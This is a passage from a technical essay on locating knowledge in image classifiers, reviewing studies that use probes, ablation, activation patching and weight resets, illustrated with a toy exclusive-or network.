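Instead of defending one observer, researchers can try many and see whether the answer changes. In an earlier study of BERT, Pimentel and colleagues had argued for always using the best probe, which makes every layer look alike. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that always using the simplest probe is no better a rule. They trained 50 or more probes for each representation and type of complexity, and kept those that no other probe beat on both simplicity and accuracy. These probes form the Pareto frontier, a curve showing the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

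For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the one-hot code gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the probe's weights. The code surely contains less grammar than BERT, but it identifies the word directly. Simply looking up each word's tag in the training data already gave the right answer 83% to 87% of the time in these languages.

They then set a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. The hypervolume, roughly the area under the frontier, was 0.57 for BERT in English, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the one-hot code. BERT scored highest in four of the five languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27. Two representations can therefore score about the same on an easy label and differ on a harder one. For images, two good layers may do equally well at telling a cat from a lorry but differ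 at telling apart 100 breeds of dog.

A sweep over probes still requires a way to measure their complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues used the size of a probe's weights, the rank of its weight matrix, and its ability to memorize shuffled labels, and they stress that the choice of measure affects the findings. Weight size is especially doubtful for comparing layers because it depends on the scale of the activations.

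In a recent study of image classifiers, Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well decoders could reconstruct a layer's input. They fitted a linear decoder and increasingly wide nonlinear ones to trained and random versions of the same layer. At layers with a real bottleneck, wider decoders kept recovering more, so the amount recovered depended on the observer. But in 18 of 20 cases, the same version was easier to invert with the linear decoder as with the widest one, so the comparison was much more stable than the scores. However, the study tested recovery of a layer's input rather than the object label, and it compared two versions of one layer, not layers at different depths.

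The evidence on labels is less reassuring. Huang and colleagues' estimate of the binding information in a summary token tripled when their probes could multiply activations together. Comparing layers with linear probes alone would have missed most of what a slightly stronger observer could read in that token, and the amount missed might have differed between layers.

A convincing location would have to stay the same under this kind of change in observer. The computation between the same two layers of a classifier should produce the largest rise in usable information whether the probe is linear or has one or two hidden layers. The rise should also be clearly larger than in untrained copies of the network, larger for the real classes than for random groups of them, and still present when all layers have the same number of activations. If these conditions hold, an observer would need to do a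 good deal of computation itself to do without that part of the network. If the largest rise instead moves to an earlier layer when the probe gains a hidden layer, as it moved from step B to step A in the three-pixel network, the location reflects the probe at least as much as the classifier.

No location holds for every observer, because an observer that can repeat a layer's computation gains nothing from that layer. It may therefore be most informative to report how strong a probe must be before it gains nothing from the layer. In the two-pixel network, the probe only needs to be able to do one multiplication.

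## Whether the network must use the information

A probe shows what information an outside observer can extract from a layer's activations, but the network may not use that information. On a stricter view, a component carries knowledge only if the network's answer depends on what the component holds. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

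### Readable but unused

A network can contain information about an image's correct class and still misclassify the image. *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information* reports an example in which the correct class of misclassified images could still be recovered from middle layers. It used 36 photographs and VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three others. The test relies on word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from text that are similar for related words. At each layer, it measures how similar a photograph's activations are to those of correctly classified photographs from various classes. It then compares this pattern with how similar each class name's word vector is to those of the other names. A photograph passes at a layer if its pattern is closer to that of its true class than to that of the class the network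 chose. Half would be expected to pass by chance.

At the eighth and eleventh convolutional layers, the activations were on average significantly closer to the true class (p = 0.048). The difference disappeared in the last layers. This result is weak unless the p-value already allows for the number of layers, because sixteen tests at a threshold of 0.05 produce 0.8 false positives on average. The test also compares only two classes, which is much easier than picking the right one out of 1,000.

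More recent cases come from vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns the picture into tokens and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that such models had the information needed to classify images but could not readily express it, and that adding classification examples to their training helped. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports cases in which a model could do better on perception tasks by using visual information it already contains.

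Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the output probabilities changed. He selected 83 cases in which the blur had barely changed Qwen3-VL's output and tested six models on them. Linear probes on each model's own vision encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the most likely next word or word fragment changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. On cases where the blur had changed the output, the probes reached 86% to 91% accuracy and the answers changed more often.

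However, an encoder can encode that a region is blurred without encoding what was in it. The model's answer may also have been right already. On one set of questions about which objects a picture contained, Qwen3-VL was wrong only 10.5% of the time in the fifth of cases where blurring mattered least. The rest of the picture may often have been enough to answer the question, since in a sample of 200 cases, blurring the relevant region left the output nearly unchanged 42% of the time, but blurring the whole picture did so only 6% of the time. Zhang's result shows that a readable difference often does not affect the answer, which is a weaker claim than that the models ignore the objects.

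### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is removal, which fixes a component's activations at one value, usually zero, so that they no longer depend on the image. Erasure takes out information about one property, such as colour, and leaves the rest. In replacement, or activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one image, then runs it on a second image with a component's activations replaced by those from the first run. If this moves the answer towards the one the network gave for the first image, the component influences the answer.

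The next table applies removal and replacement to the exclusive-or network. For replacement, the activations come from an image drawn at random.

| Component | Label information (bits) | Accuracy after setting it to 0 | Answers changed by replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Both pixels | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| OR unit | 0.31 | 50% | 31% |
| AND unit | 0.31 | 75% | 31% |
| Hidden layer | 1 | 50% | 50% |
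| Output | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The first row shows that a network can use an input that carries no information about the label. The input is a single pixel, and the network's answer changes whenever that pixel changes.

The OR and AND units carry the same amount of information, but setting OR to zero lowers accuracy twice as much as setting AND to zero. This difference comes from the choice of zero. If we instead fix either unit at its average activation (0.75 for OR, 0.25 for AND), accuracy is 75% in both cases.

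Erasure usually starts from a linear probe. If the probe reads a property along the direction d, the researcher subtracts the part of the activations t that lies along d:

t′ = t − (t·d / d·d) d

In the hidden layer, the label equals OR minus AND, so d = (1, −1). Erasure changes the layer's three values from (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1). OR minus AND is then zero for every image, so the network always outputs 0. A logistic observer gets no information from the new values, but an unlimited observer still gets the full bit, because (½, ½) occurs only with label 1. Erasure therefore depends on the choice of observer as much as probing does. If the next layers are nonlinear, the network may also be able to use the remaining information.

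### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most to one class are also the ones a network needs. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation for the class that excites it most and b is its average for all the other classes. The AND unit has a selectivity of 1, because it responds only to images with label 0, and the OR unit has a selectivity of 0.33.

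"On the importance of single directions for generalization" reports experiments that set units, or whole channels in convolutional networks, to zero. The networks were a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 for digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. Mutual information between the unit and the class was generally a poor predictor of the damage too. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, increased the mutual information in the channels but made the networks less sensitive to losing them, so a network evidently doesn't have to depend more on a channel that has more class information.

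The researchers chose zero partly because fixing channels at their average activation did more damage in CIFAR-10 networks. But in the exclusive-or network, the average did less damage than zero, so neither value is a safe default.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides most of the damage. They studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.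 Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage, but the classes that lost the most accuracy usually matched what the unit responded to. A unit's selectivity also predicted this damage to single classes well.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for that class on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on other images. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the training labels named only scenes. Removing these four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%.

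| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. Across all classes, removing the top 20 units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. This locates each class very clearly among the units of one layer, but Bau and colleagues had already chosen the layer. The experiment therefore does not show whether the last convolutional layer has more knowledge than the one before it.

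### Skipping whole blocks

Researchers can also remove whole steps of the computation. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a 15-layer VGG network, where each layer feeds only the next, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block's own computation while keeping its skip connection made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. With ten blocks deleted this way, the error was about 20%, compared with 90% for guessing.

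Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. Data can pass through each residual block or skip it, so 54 blocks provide 2⁵⁴ paths from the image to the output. Deleting one block closes half of them and leaves the rest intact. The VGG network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

Deleting a layer or block tests how well the rest of the network works without it. If the damage measured knowledge, every layer of the VGG network would have all of it and most residual blocks would have almost none. Neither conclusion is sensible. Deleting a VGG layer gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training, so the next layer could fail even if the label were easy to read from that input. The residual blocks clearly matter together, since the error rises smoothly as more of them are deleted.

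### Replacing tokens in a vision transformer

Replacement can test single tokens at each depth of a vision transformer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared replacement with linear probing in a 12-layer transformer trained to count one to ten black shapes. Each shape filled whole patches of the image, so every patch token belonged either to an object or to the background. The network reached 100% accuracy on new images.

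One pair of images had two shapes, A and B, in the first image and only A in the second. In the early layers, copying B's token from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, although A was present in both images. The token evidently contained some information about the total count, but linear probes decoded little of the count from such tokens there. In the final layers, the probes decoded it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer.

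Probes could also read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token in the middle layers, which could overwrite what they had copied. They call this interpretation preliminary.

The network's design explains part of the result. The output layer of a standard vision transformer reads only the summary token, so after the last attention block the patch tokens cannot affect the answer, whatever they contain. The probes in the middle layers may have been weak partly because there were too few examples, since each token had 768 activations and there were only 750 training images. The information may also have been imprecise. In a pair of images with three shapes and one shape, copying the shared shape's token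 raised the answer from 1 to 2 at the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs, but they used only artificial images and one trained network.

*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) applied a related method, causal tracing, to the vision encoders of larger models. The tokens that strongly influenced the answer often lay outside the part of the image that showed the target. An object's position in the image is therefore a poor guide to which tokens the model relies on for it.

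### Why full layers all come out the same

Replacement cannot rank one full layer above another. Let f be the part of a network that turns an image x into the full layer T, and let g be everything after it, so the network's answer is g(f(x)). Now run the network on x, but replace T with the activations from another image x′. The answer becomes

g(f(x′))

which is exactly the answer that the network gives to x′. This is true at every depth, and also at the pixels, where f does nothing and g is the whole network. It is even true of an untrained network. If a researcher draws x′ at random, its answer always determines the output, so by this test the pixels and every full layer have complete control.

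In the exclusive-or network, the image (0, 1) has label 1. If we replace both pixels with those of (1, 1), or both hidden activations with those for (1, 1), the network outputs 0.

Removing a full layer gives the same result at every depth, for a similar reason. If all the activations at one depth are constant, the output is the same for every image, and accuracy falls to that of a constant guess. Erasing all information about the label from any full layer would have the same effect, because no later layer could recover it. Linear erasure can lower accuracy more at one depth than at another, depending on how much label information survives and whether the later layers can use it.

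Interventions can still distinguish between parallel components, which carry different activations at the same depth. In the counting network, the answer depends on the object tokens in the early layers and on the summary token at the end, so comparing the same token at several depths shows when the information reaches it. A residual block also works in parallel with its own skip connection, so deleting blocks one at a time can rank them. But at each depth, the full set of tokens or parallel paths fully determines the answer. If one token's influence rises with depth, that influence has moved there from other tokens, and the total has stayed the same.

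### Two copies of the same unit

Even for parallel components, removing a component can fail to reveal information that the network uses. Suppose we give the exclusive-or network a second OR unit identical to the first. The output unit gives each OR unit a weight of 1 and the AND unit a weight of −2, with a bias of −0.5. This network classifies all four images correctly, and still does after we remove either OR unit, but removing both lowers its accuracy to 50%. If we removed only one unit at a time, we would conclude that neither OR unit matters.

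Whether replacement detects a copy depends on which images the researcher pairs. For the image (0, 0), switching on a single OR unit with the activation from (0, 1) changes the answer from 0 to 1. For the image (0, 1), switching off a single OR unit doesn't change the answer.

Training can encourage a network to copy information across units. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout and gave some of them random labels to memorize. The memorizing networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped during training. Beyond that point, they were much more sensitive to removal than networks trained on true labels. This fits the researchers' expectation that a network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in just enough units.

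Removing groups of units would reveal such copies, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 4 × 10³⁵ groups of 20. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Ten such removals lowered a class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect. But a search that starts with single units can overlook a pair of perfect copies, because removing either copy alone has no effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that relying on single-unit removal could explain why studies of selective units have disagreed.

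The backup may take over the work only after the removal. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled attention in three vision-language models, which left the image tokens with less information about their surroundings. The language model largely made up for the loss, although the encoder normally supplies it with visual information it can read directly. A small effect after removal therefore shows that the model can manage without a component's contribution, but the intact model may still rely on it.

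The same problem appears when the image and the question supply overlapping information. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the image to the question in LLaVA, the effects were weakest on tasks where their information overlapped most.

### Knowledge that nobody acts on

In another post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint considered defining knowledge by its effect on action. He imagined a go-kart whose computer uses camera images of an upcoming right turn to plan its steering. If someone swapped the turn for a left one at the last moment, the kart would handle the left turn worse than if it had been approaching one all along. By this definition, the kart has accumulated knowledge of the turn to the extent that the swap makes it drive worse.

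A second kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course and continues, while a hard drive records all its sensor data. This kart has higher mutual information with the track than the first, but a swap would not change how it drives, so it has less knowledge under the definition. The definition therefore ranks the two karts correctly, unlike mutual information.

Flint nevertheless rejected it because of another example. The crew of a sailing ship draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone acts on it. Flint thought it would be strange to deny that knowledge had accumulated on board.

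One reader objected that the hard drive deserves the same treatment, since someone could retrieve it and find accurate recordings. This reader proposed a distinction much like duck_master's between knowledge and actionable knowledge. On this view, the map and the drive differ in how much computation their users would need. Another reader suggested that a region holds accessible knowledge if a small change, such as bringing the map on board, would let an agent base its behaviour on that knowledge.

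If the finding holds up, the information about the true class in the middle layers of VGG-16 is like the map. The network computed something that could have led to the right answer, but its last layers did not use it. Anyone who says that the network knew the answer must give up the requirement that its output depend on what it knows.

The go-kart test also doesn't help to locate knowledge in a classifier. A feedforward classifier takes in each image only once. If the image is swapped after the network has computed its first full layer, the answer is still based on the old image, even if that layer only copied the pixels. The same is true after every later layer, so the test gives the same result for a stored copy of the image as for the last hidden layer.

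Asking whether a small change would make the network use the information does distinguish a middle layer from the pixels. An engineer could attach a new linear output to a middle layer of VGG-16 and fit it to labelled images, and this would work much better than doing the same at the pixels. But the new output is a linear probe, so deciding how large a change still counts as small means choosing an observer again.

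## Whether the knowledge lies in the weights

An engineer who attaches a new output to a middle layer of VGG-16 must train it on labelled images before it is useful. Training changes only the new output's weights. The activations fed into the output stay the same, so whatever the output has learned about object classes must be in its weights.

The same argument applies to the whole classifier. Activations hold facts about the current image, for example that there is an edge in its upper left corner. A classifier stored on a disk has only its weights, yet most people would say it knows what cats look like, as they would of a sleeping person. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) likewise hold that whatever a network has learned from its training data is in its weights.

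### The case and the rule

Mutual information with the label misses this kind of knowledge completely. Once training is over, the weights w are constants, and learning a constant reduces nobody's uncertainty about the label of a new image:

I(w;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|w) = H(Y) − H(Y) = 0

V-information is zero too, because a constant input allows no prediction that the observer couldn't make without it.

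Even if the weights are treated as random, since they vary with the training set, they carry no information about the label of a new image. The new image and its label are independent of the training set, so this holds even for an observer who can see the image. Shannon's observer already knows how likely each label is for each image, and so has nothing to learn from a trained network.

Suppose instead that the observer does not know the rule that assigns labels to images. There are 16 possible rules for the four two-pixel images. Assume they are equally likely and that training always finds nine weights that compute the true rule.

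| What the observer sees | Bits about the label of a new image | Bits about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 0 | 0 |
| The weights | 0.22 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 4 |

The weights alone give 0.22 bits about the label because they reveal how common each label is. To name the object, the observer needs both the image and the weights, which provide the rule for classifying it. *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) also treats weights as a variable. It tests classifiers that have to tell trained networks apart using only each network's 91,481 weights and biases.

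This measure ranks the weights above the pixels, but the data processing inequality also applies to training. The weights are computed from the training set and some random numbers, so they can't carry more information about the rule than the training set does. A folder of labelled photographs would therefore score at least as high as any classifier trained on it.

### How precisely the weights must be fixed

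Achille and colleagues define the information in weights by the precision that the task demands. If adding noise to a weight leaves the loss unchanged, its exact value does not matter. If a tiny change raises the loss a lot, the weight needs many digits. They choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the training set and a distribution Q afterwards, and look for the Q that minimizes

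(average training loss with weights drawn from Q) + β · KL(Q‖P)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, is the number of bits needed to specify the weights to the precision that Q allows. The coefficient β sets how much extra loss is acceptable to save one bit. For the best Q, this divergence is the information in the weights. With β = 1, the formula is the variational code that Voita and Titov used for probes, applied to the classifier itself.

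In the exclusive-or network, the AND unit works with any bias above −2 and up to −1, if its other weights stay the same. Suppose P is uniform from −32 to 32 and β is close to zero. The best Q is then uniform over the working interval, which is 1/64 of the range, so the bias carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The biases of the OR unit and the output unit also have working intervals of length 1, so the three biases together carry 18 bits. If P covered twice the range, they would carry 21 bits.

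For larger networks, Achille and colleagues approximate the information by the curvature of the loss. Suppose that moving a weight by δ from its trained value raises the loss by hδ², and that P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ². The best normal Q, centred on the trained value, has variance

σ² = β / (2h + β/λ²)

If λ is large, this is about β/2h. Quadrupling the curvature h then halves the width of the acceptable noise and adds 1 bit. For all the weights together, the information is approximately

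½ log₂ det H + terms that do not depend on the curvature

where the matrix H describes the curvature in every direction and its determinant, det H, multiplies the curvatures of the independent directions. Achille and colleagues estimate H with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far the network's output probabilities shift when its weights move. The two nearly agree once the network classifies almost all its training images correctly.

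They trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different numbers of classes and measured the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is the sum of the curvatures. The trace was lower after training on fewer classes, and they suggest that information in the weights has a semantic role. But a network trained on fewer classes probably also saw fewer images. The trace also fell when they trained on the same task with smaller batches, so it depends on the training method as well as on what there is to learn.

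The absolute number of bits means little because it depends on P and Q. In a toy problem where a model had to estimate the mean of 100 numbers, Achille and colleagues got 4,000 to 5,000 nats with the best normal P. They got about 4 nats with the P that is best on average over all possible training sets, which turns the divergence into the mutual information between the weights and the training set. They acknowledge that the choice of P and Q is arbitrary and compare it to choosing a unit.

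More information in the weights also does not indicate more knowledge. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) describes two extremes: weights that memorize the whole training set, and weights that are constant or pure noise. The memorizing network has the most information about its training images but may be useless on new ones.

The definition does help set the noise level when measuring how much the activations reveal about the image. Achille and colleagues add as much noise to the weights as the loss allows at a given β, then count only the information about the image that remains in the activations. β is still a choice, but the noise in each direction now depends on how much that direction matters for the network's task.

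### Resetting one layer at a time

These measurements treat the network as a whole. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested layers one at a time. After training a network, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, left the others as trained, and measured the error on new images without further training. In another version, they gave the layer fresh random weights from the same distribution.

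Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights severely reduced accuracy, but resetting any later layer had little effect. Giving any layer fresh random weights reduced accuracy to chance.

Neither the starting weights nor fresh random weights contain anything about digits, so lost knowledge cannot explain the difference between the two tests. The starting weights have an advantage because the other layers learned alongside them. Suppose a two-pixel network has 40 random ReLU units in its hidden layer, and training changes only the output weights. Resetting the hidden layer to its starting weights has no effect, since training never changed it. Replacing it with fresh random weights would usually ruin the answers, because the output weights fit the original units. Everything that training contributed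 is in the output layer, though it works only with that particular hidden layer. Restoring the starting weights is therefore the better test of which layers hold something the network needs from training.

On CIFAR-10, VGG networks were also sensitive in their early layers and tolerant in later ones. In ResNets, the sensitive blocks were spread through the network, often at the start of a new stage, where the image shrinks. The table gives error rates for the other blocks. The third column is an average over blocks restored one at a time. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks with all of these blocks either kept at their starting weights or left out.

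| Network and images | Normal training | One block restored | Blocks never trained | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

Single blocks mattered less in the deeper network and more on the harder task. In simple networks, resetting a layer did less harm when the layers were wider. A layer's importance evidently depends on how much spare capacity the others have. The networks in the table were trained without batch normalization and weight decay, two common training aids that would have lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet error to 25.0%. Networks trained with these aids still had both sensitive and robust layers.

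A layer that tolerates being reset to its initial values may still hold knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the tolerant layers of a digit classifier at once, the classifier failed, although it still worked when they reset about half of its layers, alternating with trained ones. Resetting one layer at a time can miss knowledge that several layers share, just as removing one unit at a time misses knowledge that another unit duplicates.

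Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, connected resets with precision. They restored each convolution of a ResNet-18 separately and found that most hardly mattered, while the second convolution in the first block of stage 2 was critical. The distance a convolution's weights had moved in training did not explain the difference. Their measure, module criticality, is the smallest value of

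α²d² / σ²

that keeps the average training error below a chosen limit. Here d is the distance between the starting and trained weights, α is the fraction of that distance the layer has to keep, and σ is the size of the noise added to its weights. If a layer can go all the way back, α is 0 and so is its criticality.

Their proof also relates criticality to the information in the weights. If P is centred on the starting weights and has a suitable width, a layer with k weights carries at most about

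½ k log₂(1 + α²d²/(kσ²))

bits. So each layer can have its own score, and the pixels, which have no weights, need no score. But the score measures how much training had to fix in the layer, including anything it got wrong. When Chatterji and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, the network's error on new images rose from 4.6% to 35%, and its total criticality was higher than that of the network with correct labels.

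### Different weights, same classifier

Many sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. If we swap the OR and AND units, along with their output weights, the network's outputs stay the same. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, so an exact description of its weights uses about 3,900 bits to specify an order that doesn't affect the output.

Rescaling is a bigger problem for a measure that compares layers. If we multiply the AND unit's two weights and its bias by 8, the unit behaves as before, but its bias now works anywhere in an interval of length 8. With the same P, the bias carries 3 bits instead of 6. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a layer's weights and biases by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights by the same number without changing any of the network's answers. The information per layer therefore depends on the scale of the weights, unless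 P changes with that scale.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested measures computed from the weights alone. One popular measure is the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from a layer's weights. An exponent between 2 and 6 is supposed to indicate good training. They trained 100 digit classifiers, each with five hidden layers of 512 units, to an average accuracy of 96.8%, and every layer's average exponent fell in that range. Restoring the starting weights of the third, fourth or fifth layer often preserved accuracy but moved the exponent far outside the range. Fresh random weights ruined some networks but left the exponent near 5. The exponent therefore could not identify which layers the classifier needed. The paper reports the same failure for a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

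Other recent work combines weights with activations. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network to imitate the MLP blocks of vision transformers using features that are rarely active and easier to interpret. The second network's weights show how strongly one feature, such as fur texture, feeds another, such as four-legged animal. They multiplied the strength of each connection by the share of images in which both features were active. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they then fixed the ten most strongly connected features at their average values.

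| Features fixed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Ten chosen by weights alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Ten chosen by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Ten chosen by both | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The weights contained something useful about the classes, since choosing by weights alone lowered accuracy more than choosing at random. But the best choice also required images, because large weights can connect features that are rarely active together. The weights belonged to the imitating network, so the result depends on how well that network copies the original.

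*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looks for the layers that hold knowledge of a given object or style in models that generate images from text. It ranks layers by how much the relevant words contribute through attention while the model generates an image. This is a measurement of activations, so despite the paper's title, it locates where the model uses the knowledge during generation.

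### Lost knowledge or a broken fit

A weight of −1 means nothing on its own, and resetting weights can lower accuracy simply because the layers no longer fit together. If we swap the weights of the OR and AND units but leave the output unit unchanged, the output unit computes AND minus OR minus 0.5. This is never above zero, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Yet the network still contains the same nine numbers, and the hidden layer still carries the full bit about the label.

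Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in real networks. In some ResNets with batch normalization, restoring a layer's weights from the end of the first pass through the training images hurt performance more than restoring its starting weights. The layer had learned from every training image by then, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the weights change sharply early in training and that the network later rebalances its layers.

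Some later changes may even be harmful. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that early layers become robust to disturbances near the start of training and then lose some of that robustness. It proposes partly returning weights to earlier values, and reports better results than competing methods.

One way to avoid a broken fit is to look at a layer's output by itself. Spiridonov and colleagues did this with their decoders, but they did not test whether the layer helped to recognize objects.

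Another way is to leave the layer untrained from the start, so that the other layers can adapt to it. In the ResNet-152, keeping most blocks at their starting weights raised the error by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on ImageNet, so the remaining layers could not fully compensate. This is good evidence about how much the architecture needs those blocks to be trained, but weaker evidence about where a normally trained network stores its knowledge, because the remaining layers may have learned things that the frozen blocks would otherwise have learned.

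Retraining after a reset has the same drawback. *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a ResNet-20 that kept only its first block while the deeper layers were reset to random weights. After retraining on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92.0% originally. The deeper layers may have held most of the knowledge before the reset and relearned it from the labelled images.

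A fairer test would repair the fit without providing any labels. After a reset, a researcher could reorder and rescale the layer's units to match the originals as closely as possible on unlabelled images. This would completely undo the exchange of the OR and AND units. If the reset layer still did serious damage after this repair, a poor fit would be a much less plausible explanation.
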